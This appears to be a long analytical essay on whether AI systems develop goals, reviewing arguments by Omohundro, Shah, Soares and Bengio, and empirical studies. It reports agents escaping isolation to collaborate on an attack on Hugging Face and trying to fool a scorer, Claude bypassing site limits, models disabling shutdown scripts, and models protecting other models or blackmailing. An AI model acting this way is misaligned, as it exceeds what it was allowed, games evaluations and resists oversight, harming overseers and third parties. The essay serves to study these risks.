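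Human checking takes up a larger share of a project's time as the AI system gets faster. Suppose an AI system takes nine hours to do a project and a person takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check saves 10% of the time. If the system becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes in 5.4 minutes but the check still takes an hour, so dropping the check makes the project about twelve times faster. The check may also become less useful. Branwen describes chess contests in which people played with computer help. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

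He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study or which experiment to run learns more efficiently. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help. But many of his examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image a network processes. A network can make those choices without steering anything outside itself, so they don't show that better systems will pursue goals in the world.

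Shah objects to the argument from demand because people want goal-directed behaviour from themselves and the AI system together, not necessarily from the system alone. For example, a manager could decide each morning what the system should do, and the system could plan only for that day. Shah concedes that if the system were much more intelligent than the manager, it would probably be best to let it make most decisions, and it could then look mostly goal-directed.

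Demand is therefore a strong reason to expect AI systems with goals within a task, including very long tasks such as running a company. Customers have much less reason to want goals that outlast the task, since a system that kept pursuing last year's target would be a nuisance. However, a commenter on Shah's argument suggested that people might want an AI system with fixed goals to protect them against manipulation of their own values. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says that some people might deliberately give AI a goal of self-preservation, either to make it seem more human or because they would be happy for it to replace humanity.

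### Training

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. One simple version changes the system's internal settings, θ, like this:

θ ← θ + α × r × ∇ log π(a | h)

Here r is the reward, α sets the step size, and π(a | h) is the probability of taking action a after history h. The last term, ∇ log π(a | h), is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Suppose a robot has a single setting θ and puts a piece of rubbish in the bin with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). θ starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. The robot bins the rubbish, and a person presses a button that gives it a reward of 1. If α is 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. Without a reward, θ would have stayed at 0.

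If the reward depends on results, this process strengthens whatever produces those results. A fixed sequence of movements might be enough in a single room, but to do well in thousands of different rooms, the robot needs something that finds the rubbish and the bin wherever they are. Such a robot would satisfy the goal-pursuit reading.

It doesn't follow that the robot wants reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which are mostly about the task. Suppose the robot later learns that pressing the button produces reward. Its training has strengthened responses to rubbish, but never a plan to press the button. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it can also predict that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish.

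One reply is that training selects the systems that get the most reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people did not make that their overriding aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. For example, if a robot gets a reward only for reaching a certain square, and that square is the only red thing in the room, a robot that seeks reward can score the same as one that seeks the square or one that seeks red things.

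Turner's argument applies to algorithms like the one above, which adjust behaviour directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports Branwen's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Turner has also withdrawn part of his case in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He had assumed that a system would form other goals before it knew what reward was, but language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

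*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the view that training leaves a system indifferent to what graders reward. The study used versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which graders reward a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user, wants the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 points. This gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. The result leaves open whether the system values the grader's approval for its own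 sake or as a means to something else.

A system can also do what graders once rewarded without pursuing a goal. The blogger nostalgebraist gives an example in *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026). If every training environment had the same security hole, a system might simply learn the command that exploits it and keep typing that command on machines where it does nothing.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes three kinds of system that could do equally well in training. A *reward-seeker* has the same goal in every task, which is to get a high reward. A *schemer* has a long-term goal, such as producing paperclips, and earns high reward so that developers will deploy it. The third kind has a mix of motives and habits, each active in some situations, and may have no goal beyond the task at hand. As long as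 all three behave the same way, reward can't distinguish between them.

Mallen and Shlegeris expect varied training to make a very detailed patchwork of habits less likely. When a system meets a new environment where none of its habits fit, a general motive such as seeking reward may still lead it to the right action, and training then strengthens that motive. But if developers use only a handful of grading methods, the system might do well with a separate motive for each.

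Shah has given a reason to doubt that training will produce lasting goals. Training usually consists of separate episodes, and a system that spent an episode earning money to use after it ended would do badly at its assigned task. A commenter replied that a system that learned to care about some result might not learn to stop caring when the episode ends. A schemer also avoids the penalty Shah describes, because it does the task well for the sake of what comes afterwards.

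Training on results is therefore good evidence for goals within the kinds of task that developers reward, and weaker evidence for goals that carry over from one task to another. Such training permits lasting goals but doesn't specifically favour them. A system's goals might also change after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that this model leaves out the effects of a system's own reflection. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that modest motives could develop into long-term ones while a system is in use, for instance as its copies share information.

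### Ability

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that being able to complete long, difficult tasks is more or less the same thing as having something like desires. Long plans keep running into obstacles, so a system that reliably completes them must keep returning to its target. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behavioural sense, and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say that it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

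Soares's argument partly redefines "wanting", and he says the point seems almost tautological. If "wanting" means reaching an outcome despite varied obstacles, then a system that can complete long tasks despite varied obstacles wants to complete them. But his definition excludes far more than the textbook's definition of an agent, including both the calculator and the dung beetle. Showing that a system can complete such tasks therefore shows that it pursues goals, at least within the task.

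Soares goes further and predicts that such a system will treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. This doesn't follow from the definition, because a system could work around missing files and broken tools and still stop when its user told it to. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that a system could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that integrity could take priority when the two conflict.

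In the discussion under Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but thought Soares had overstated the connection between wanting and the ability to do long tasks. One objection was that a language model could suggest the next step towards any goal in its instructions, while other software carried out the steps. Together they could complete a long task, and people could redirect them by changing the instructions. A defender of Soares replied that such a system would be very safe but would still count as wanting things. The two sides could agree about everything the system does, so whether it counts as "wanting" doesn't determine how dangerous it is.

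Soares also claims that a system's goals need not be the ones its developers trained it to pursue, though by his own account he argues for this even less. Wanting food, warmth and admiration once helped people pass on their genes, and people still want these things after inventing birth control. If AI is similar, systems that become capable could also acquire goals that nobody intended and that span tasks or last a long time. But this depends on how training shapes goals, since a system can be good at long tasks whether its goals last for an hour or a century. Pressure to avoid waste, which Grace sees as a force for goal-directedness, doesn't determine how long goals last either.

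Shah considers human beings weak evidence that intelligence comes with lasting goals, because they are close to a single case. Octopuses and other intelligent animals may add a few more cases, but evolution produced all of them, and developers can build AI by other methods.

### Simplicity

A list of rules gets longer with every situation it covers, while a planner with a goal can handle new situations without getting longer. Suppose each situation needs a 100-bit rule, and a planner takes 10,000 bits including its goal. The planner is then shorter than the list when there are more than 100 situations. If training tends to find compact programs that score well, it may therefore tend to find programs that plan toward goals.

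Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that simplicity could favour both reward-seekers and schemers over a patchwork, because one general motive can produce good behaviour everywhere. Counting possible goals favours schemers over reward-seekers, because a vast number of long-term goals would lead a system to seek deployment. Speed favours reward-seekers, which don't have to work out how a high score would help them later. It may favour habits even more, since they need hardly any reasoning. A schemer that did nothing in training except earn reward might also lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker.

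Bengio and colleagues argue from simplicity that a system that only explains data is unlikely to have hidden goals. In their framework, each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, so adding ten bits of instructions for a secret agenda divides that probability by 1,024. This is compatible with the argument for planners, because a goal can shorten a program that has to act well in many situations, even though it lengthens a theory that only has to explain data.

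Even for a program that acts, simplicity is a better reason to expect a planner than to expect any particular goal, because the planner can take its goal from a user's instructions. Simplicity therefore gives moderate support for expecting goals within a task and some support for expecting a fixed aim across tasks. It supports expecting lasting goals mainly because there are many possible ones, but counting possible goals is a poor guide unless training is about equally likely to produce each one.

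### Capable systems without broad goals

People could meet much of the demand for AI with systems that have narrower goals or none. A planner could propose a bridge design or a treatment, and people could decide whether to use it. Separate services could each do one job, such as driving a car or running laboratory equipment, with limited information and few possible actions. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents of this kind might be safe enough if they cannot escape control, but warn that several such agents could collude.

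Shah gives the example of a system that learns to imitate a person. If the person changes goals, the system does too, so long as it keeps learning from them. A more capable imitator should copy the person more accurately, but need not get better at achieving what the person wants. However, an accurate imitation of someone who seeks power would also seek power, and predicting what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation may require planning as that person does.

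Bengio and colleagues propose a more detailed alternative called *Scientist AI*. They divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness, and *affordances*, meaning the actions open to a system. They argue that loss of control is a danger only if an AI has all three. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to answer questions with probabilities.

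One component, the world model, produces theories to explain a body of data. The other, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It is meant to average over all the theories, with each theory weighted by how well it fits the data and how short it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

Suppose two equally short theories fit the data equally well. One puts the chance that a new drug causes serious harm at 20%, and the other puts it at zero. The system should answer 10%, while a system that settled on one theory might answer zero.

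Since each question has only one correct probability, a perfectly trained system could not choose among answers according to their effects. Training adjusts the system to fit fixed data and doesn't reward it for changing anything in the world. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next. Predictions that affect what they predict remain a problem, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. For these, Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if nobody acted on its answer.

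A real network would only approximate these probabilities, and the 2025 proposal notes that researchers had so far tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One assumption is that such predictors are rare to begin with. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which training does not directly encourage. The proof doesn't cover building the predictor into an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes using the predictor alongside agents that would still have their own goals, to forecast the consequences of actions such as installing a software update.

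### When people follow every plan

If people carry out every plan a planner gives them, the people and the planner together have much the same effects as an agent. In Karnofsky's terms, the only difference is whether the program displays the best action or executes it. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, including the new observations in the next question, and repeating the process.

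Blind trust has this effect only with some kinds of answer. If people began doing the opposite of what an agent advised, a competent agent would change its advice to achieve its goal. An accurate forecast of rain, however, stays the same whether or not people take umbrellas. Acting on the forecast has consequences, but the forecaster didn't choose its answer to produce them.

A planner chooses plans based on their expected consequences. If asked for the plan most likely to make a factory profitable, it might include steps that make the plan hard to cancel, because a cancelled plan would fail. This could happen even if the planner doesn't care about the factory and keeps no goal after answering. People who followed the plan without understanding it could still lose the ability to change course.

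Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous instrumental goals could reappear when people ask for plans. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI estimate each plan's chance of causing harm and block the plan if the estimate is too high. An automatic check would avoid much of the delay caused by human checking. They add that the checker must be at least as capable as the system it checks, or the system might evade it.

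## How coherently language-model agents pursue goals

The arguments from demand, training and ability are about what kind of systems people will build, but researchers can also examine systems that already exist. Many of these are *language-model agents*, in which a language model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. To judge whether such an agent pursues a goal, researchers can ask whether it finds another way when something blocks it, whether it steers towards the same thing in different settings, and whether a simpler description, such as "it follows its prompt", would predict its behaviour just as well.

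### Steering towards a goal in the prompt

An agent that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart by testing models on the parts of a task as well as on the whole. They define goal-directedness (GD) as how far a model uses its abilities towards the goal in its prompt:

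GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

The full-use score is an estimate of what the model would achieve if it did every part of the task as well as it does that part alone. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Picking two at random gives 16 cm on average. If the model measures blocks well enough to average 17.8 cm, but its towers average only 17.2 cm, its GD is (17.2 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still have a GD of 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

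Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four tasks with simulated blocks. Each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10% of its height, which the models could reduce by averaging several measurements. For a 10 cm block, averaging sixteen measurements cut the typical error from 1 cm to 0.25 cm. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed the heights for a larger task than when it only had to report a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

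The models handled disruption better. In one task, the software replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still came close to the best their abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that some make more effort than others fairly consistently. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what it could have built.

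These scores measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. So a low score could mean that a model has weak goals or a different goal. The tests also date from spring 2025 and leave out reasoning models because those kept making up the environment's replies. They therefore provide little evidence about how persistent the agents of 2026 are.

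*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, could find its way through a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but mirroring the grid, rotating it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. That rules out describing its behavior as a fixed habit, such as tending to go right.

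Some of the grids contained a key:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and the key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| The door is gone, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

When there was a door, the agent took the detour that the goal required. When there was no door, it still collected the key in about one run in six, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. This looks a little like the dung beetle plugging its nest without the ball. More charitably, the model may have taken the prompt's explanation of what keys and doors were for as a hint to fetch the key.

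Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity. From it, the classifiers could recover a coarse map of where the agent and the goal were, along with some of the agent's upcoming moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in words, its activity carried less information about the layout and more about the next move. These results make it less likely that the agent was only following a list of habits, but they don't prove that the map guides its moves, because a classifier can find information that a model doesn't use.

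In these experiments, we can predict the agent's behaviour well by assuming that it follows its prompt or that it pursues a goal. The prompt names a destination and leaves the agent to work out the moves. An agent that reliably does this in mirrored grids and grids with locked doors fits the second description on a small scale, though its goal comes from the prompt and would change with a different one.

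### Consistent answers and inconsistent mistakes

Goals that a model brings to every prompt would be more worrying. *Utility Engineering* (2025) collected the choices language models made between scenarios and looked for a utility function that fit those choices. It found that the models' stated preferences were fairly consistent, and more so in more capable models.

Unlike fitting a utility function to a twitching robot, this result is not trivial, because the researchers described the outcomes beforehand and couldn't redefine them afterwards to make the choices fit. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, which allow 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, patterns of choice. Only about 3.6 million of those correspond to a ranking from best to worst. A model that chose at random would produce a consistent ranking about once in ten million attempts.

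However, these are answers to questions, and answering a question isn't an attempt to bring about the outcome it describes. *Utility Engineering* raises the possibility that models merely parrot opinions, and treats consistency as evidence against it. But a model that had learned to parrot one coherent set of opinions would also answer consistently, and it could still never act on those opinions while booking a flight or fixing a program. A better test of goal pursuit would give an agent an unrelated job and an easy chance to promote an outcome it had said it preferred, then check whether it did so.

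Mistakes provide another kind of evidence. If a model has a goal that its developers didn't intend, its failures should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same question at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They used versions of this split suited to multiple-choice questions and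 to software repairs checked by automatic tests.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. A larger share of their error came from variance on questions where they reasoned for longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The same was true of software repairs that took more steps.

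Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became less consistent or stayed about the same. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Based on these findings, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

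The evidence for that forecast is weaker than the evidence for the measurements. A student who badly wants to pass an exam but doesn't know an answer may guess B one day and D another, even though her goal hasn't changed. Likewise, a model could try equally hard for the correct answer every time and still have high error-incoherence.

Error-incoherence is also a ratio, variance divided by total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 12 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has 0.5 and 1.5. Error-incoherence is 25% for the small model and 75% for the larger one, even though the larger model's answers vary less. Hägele and colleagues state that total error can fall while this share rises.

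They also say that their tasks rewarded roughly what people wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, most errors would become consistent ones as models improve, because a better model would pursue the wrong target more accurately.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with faulty tasks in a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a given program by exploiting a given flaw, but for many of the programs this was impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed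 to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

The agents adapted to obstacles. When one approach failed, they tried others, divided the work and passed on what they had learned. They also made confident predictions that were wrong, interfered with each other, and sometimes crashed their own runs.

The agents' reasons are more informative than their persistence. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, and submitting those answers would have been enough to pass. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would check how they got each answer, so they held back and looked for ways to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't using. An agent that habitually submitted answers as soon as it had them would have acted quite differently. To predict what these agents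 did, one has to know that they wanted to pass and mistakenly believed the scorer would check their methods. Dennett's intentional stance is most useful in situations like this.

METR used an AI system to label the motives that 100 agents expressed in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
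| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect everything that affects its behaviour.

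These agents went beyond their instructions, which allowed only one way of attacking one program. Many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found a few agents that limited their actions for ethical reasons, including one that vetoed a plan to email a researcher, but no agent tried to alert a person.

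One of the investigators wrote a personal account on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explanation is simpler than a secret long-term plan and fits most of what METR describes, but it still implies that the agents had a goal strong enough to override their instructions.

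It fits less well with the agents that put their own tasks at risk. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances but would give the others information. An agent that cared only about its own score had no reason to do this, unless it thought its score was already lost. Several did think so, and one that still had a large budget decided that its prospects might be close to zero. A researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some of the helping may have been a trained habit that carried over to a situation where nobody wanted it.

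The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is not an estimate of how often such agents break rules, because most of the agents in the test never used the message board, and those that found it usually had impossible tasks. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent. But more than 90% of the agents active on the board before the attack joined in.

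Less dramatic cases have come from ordinary use as well as from tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done. Mostly it worked around a restriction, such as a limit on access to some data, instead of stopping. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

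In these cases, the agent treated a rule as an obstacle to the result it was after. This behavior was adaptive and occurred on different sites and for different jobs. But the result the agent was after changed with each job, while its way of working stayed the same. Most of the cases can be described as the agent doing what the user asked and giving too little weight to other people's rules. Anthropic's report is also a collection of failures, so it can't show how often Claude met a restriction and stopped.

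Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), some Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Such access is weaker evidence of a goal that overrides instructions, because an agent told to attack a practice target can do real damage just by carrying out the exercise if the target turns out to be real.

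### Avoiding shutdown

The risk argument most directly predicts that agents will resist being switched off. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a simple task and warned them that they might get a message saying their machine was about to shut down. It asked them in the prompt to allow the shutdown even if they hadn't finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working.

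Critics blamed the instructions for the resistance to shutdown. The prompt told the model to complete a task and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, and early versions didn't say which mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment and attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

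Palisade had also tried clearer prompts. In the strongest, it told the model that it must allow the shutdown and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* reports that clearer wording reduced the resistance, but that OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the script. So ambiguity can explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior, but it can't fully explain every model's.

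A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. Behaviour varied widely between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is hard to explain as a sensible reading of an ambiguous request, because developers generally mean the system prompt to carry at least as much authority as the user's message.

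At least three explanations are possible, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | If the prompt clearly puts shutdown first | If the task is already finished |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread which instruction came first | It allows the shutdown | It allows the shutdown |
| The model is set on finishing the task | It may still resist | It allows the shutdown |
| The model wants to stay on for other reasons | It may still resist | It may still resist |

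The stubborn cases fit either of the last two rows. The middle row needs fewer assumptions, since developers train reasoning models heavily on automatically graded problems, and a model trained that way may keep working towards a correct answer whatever else the prompt says. Offering such a model a shutdown after it has submitted its answers would test more directly whether staying on is one of its goals.

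Even if the middle row is right, the result matters for the risk argument, because a model that disables a shutdown script to finish some easy problems is showing an instrumental drive on a small scale. These experiments don't show that any of the models has a lasting goal, which would give it a reason to resist for much longer.

### Goals that outlast the task

Most of the behaviour described so far needs only a goal within a task. The Hugging Face agents come closest to having a broader goal. They were working on hundreds of different programs, and nearly all of them were trying to get a pass from the scorer. OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May 2026, so the behaviour wasn't confined to one batch of tasks.

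This could be a goal across tasks, such as getting a high score on any task the system is given. But hundreds of agents that each wanted only to pass their own task would have behaved in much the same way. Some agents handed over their notes as their runs were ending and set up experiments whose results they would never see. Those agents were working towards something beyond their own run, though it still concerned the same test. METR's inquiry covered only a short period and didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

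Scenarios in which the model's aim conflicts with its user's provide better evidence of a goal that the prompt didn't supply. In case studies published in 2026, Anthropic describes models that acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, influencing an evaluation or steering a human coworker. Following the prompt doesn't explain this behavior, and neither does trying too hard to finish the task, since protecting another model was not the task.

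It is harder to establish how far such a motive extends. Anthropic presents the case studies as concrete examples of otherwise abstract threats, and an example can show that a behaviour is possible without showing that it is common. A model that protects another model in one scenario may have a lasting concern for other models, or it may be responding to a situation that resembles many stories about loyal machines and have no such concern when writing software. To find out, researchers would need to look for the same aim where nothing in the scenario suggests it and where pursuing it would make the model do worse at its job.

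Retraining complicates that search. Anthropic reports substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its earlier blackmail tests. If a model stops blackmailing its supervisor after further training, it may have lost the aim behind the blackmail, or it may still have that aim and have learned only that blackmail is unacceptable. It would behave the same way in the original test in either case.

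## Whether published risk arguments make the slide

Most of the well-known arguments that advanced AI will seek power are older than language-model agents, so they could not rest on experiments with such agents and had to connect "AI" to "goals" some other way. Calling every AI system an agent and then assuming that agents have goals would be equivocation. We can tell whether an argument does this only from its exact wording.

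An argument that rests on equivocation fails. A writer who says that superintelligent machines will protect themselves to achieve their goals, but never says why they would have goals, has left a premise unstated. The premise may be true, and a reader can supply it and then ask for evidence. If a writer defends the premise in one chapter but writes in another as if every machine obviously had goals, the only fault is careless wording, which can be corrected.

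### Omohundro's definition of AI

Later writers usually trace the idea of instrumental drives to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008. In the abstract, he predicts these drives in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". In the introduction, he explains that by calling a system an artificial intelligence, he means that "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". This definition excludes the input–output reading, on which his prediction would be false because even an advanced payroll program has no drives.

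Omohundro's sentence makes the step from AI to goals true by definition, and it limits the conclusion to systems that have goals. Karnofsky objected to this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he writes that "the premise I'm disputing seems embedded in its very definition of AI". Shah cites the same sentence for the opposite purpose, to show that the paper is openly about goal-directed systems. They can both be right, because the paper supports only the claim that a capable system with goals is dangerous unless its designers take care. Anyone who uses it to show that advanced AI in general will be dangerous still needs a reason other than a definition to expect goals.

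Omohundro broadened the claim when he presented the paper in March 2008. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement, "including all the systems we have discussed at this conference", whether it used neural networks, genetic algorithms or theorem provers. A theorem prover has a target, a proof of some statement, but it reaches the target inside a computation and prints the result. Omohundro's definition requires a goal that the system pursues by acting in the world, and he doesn't say why a theorem prover would acquire one as it became more powerful. His argument leaves that premise unstated and shifts from one meaning of "goal" to the other.

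Omohundro does not rely on the expected utility theorem alone to show that a machine will have an explicit goal. In the talk, he says that any agent "must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of something, or others can exploit it. Soon afterwards he says that the machine must represent its utility function explicitly and guard it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a machine can behave as if it maximized a function without containing that function, as the twitching robot does. Omohundro supports the second claim with a separate premise about self-modifying machines. He argues that a system that rewrites its own code has to specify the goal of its future versions, and that if the goal is buried somewhere in an algorithm, a stray change could turn a machine that loves books into one that burns them. He states this premise openly, along with the "assumption that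 all AIs want to be rational".

Omohundro's best-known example is a chess robot that resists when people try to turn it off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) reduces the argument to the claim that if a machine aims to play chess well, it should try to stay on, because "being turned off means that you play no chess". The strength of this argument depends on what the goal covers, since robots with different goals can both play good chess. If a robot's goal is to win as many games as possible over the next ten years, with an expected 3,000 wins, it loses nearly all of them if someone unplugs it tonight. If its goal is only to make the best move in the current position, it loses nothing by being unplugged after that move. In the talk, Omohundro assumes the longer-term goal without comment when he says that a robot that is off "plays no more games of chess".

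Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 5*, distinguish the weak claim that an AI system of ordinary design could end up with these drives from the strong claim that it very probably would. They think Omohundro supports the weak claim well, because every step from playing chess to acquiring resources makes the machine better at its original goal. They find several hidden assumptions behind the strong claim, one of which is close to the slide. Any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function, so calling an agent an expected utility maximizer "is not informative", yet people have "a strong tendency to assume such agents will behave in certain ways". They think general predictions about such agents hold only if the agents' utility functions are fairly simple.

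They also doubt that a machine would choose to become a utility maximizer. A maximizer gives up anything its utility function leaves out for even a slight gain in what the function includes. A machine that hadn't managed to write down everything it valued might therefore judge the change too dangerous.

People are their main counterexample. Many people turn down careers that would bring them power, or choose pleasures that damage their minds. If a machine could have any motivation that a person has, a very intelligent machine might do the same. A reader replied that trading some brainpower for pleasure is using a means to get an end, just as people who spend their money on a trip to Tahiti haven't shown that they never wanted money. The reply is correct, but it implies that an agent's other values can outweigh a drive, which weakens the strong claim. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggest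 treating Omohundro's agent as a simplified model, like economists' supply and demand curves, that remains useful if designers can explain where their own system departs from it.

A less sympathetic critic misreads the paper. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a blog hosted by Utrecht University, reads Omohundro as saying that AIs "of the kind we already have" are goal-seeking systems for which the end always justifies the means, but his abstract is about sufficiently advanced systems. Still, someone who had heard him at a 2008 conference, where he included every system, could easily have come away with the same impression.

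### The Google Maps dispute

In his objection, Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example of a capable program without goals. He wrote that one could fit a utility function to what it does, "as to any set of actions", but that no single quantity to be maximized drives it. It therefore has no reason to trick its user. Years later, Shah centred his essay on the first point, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

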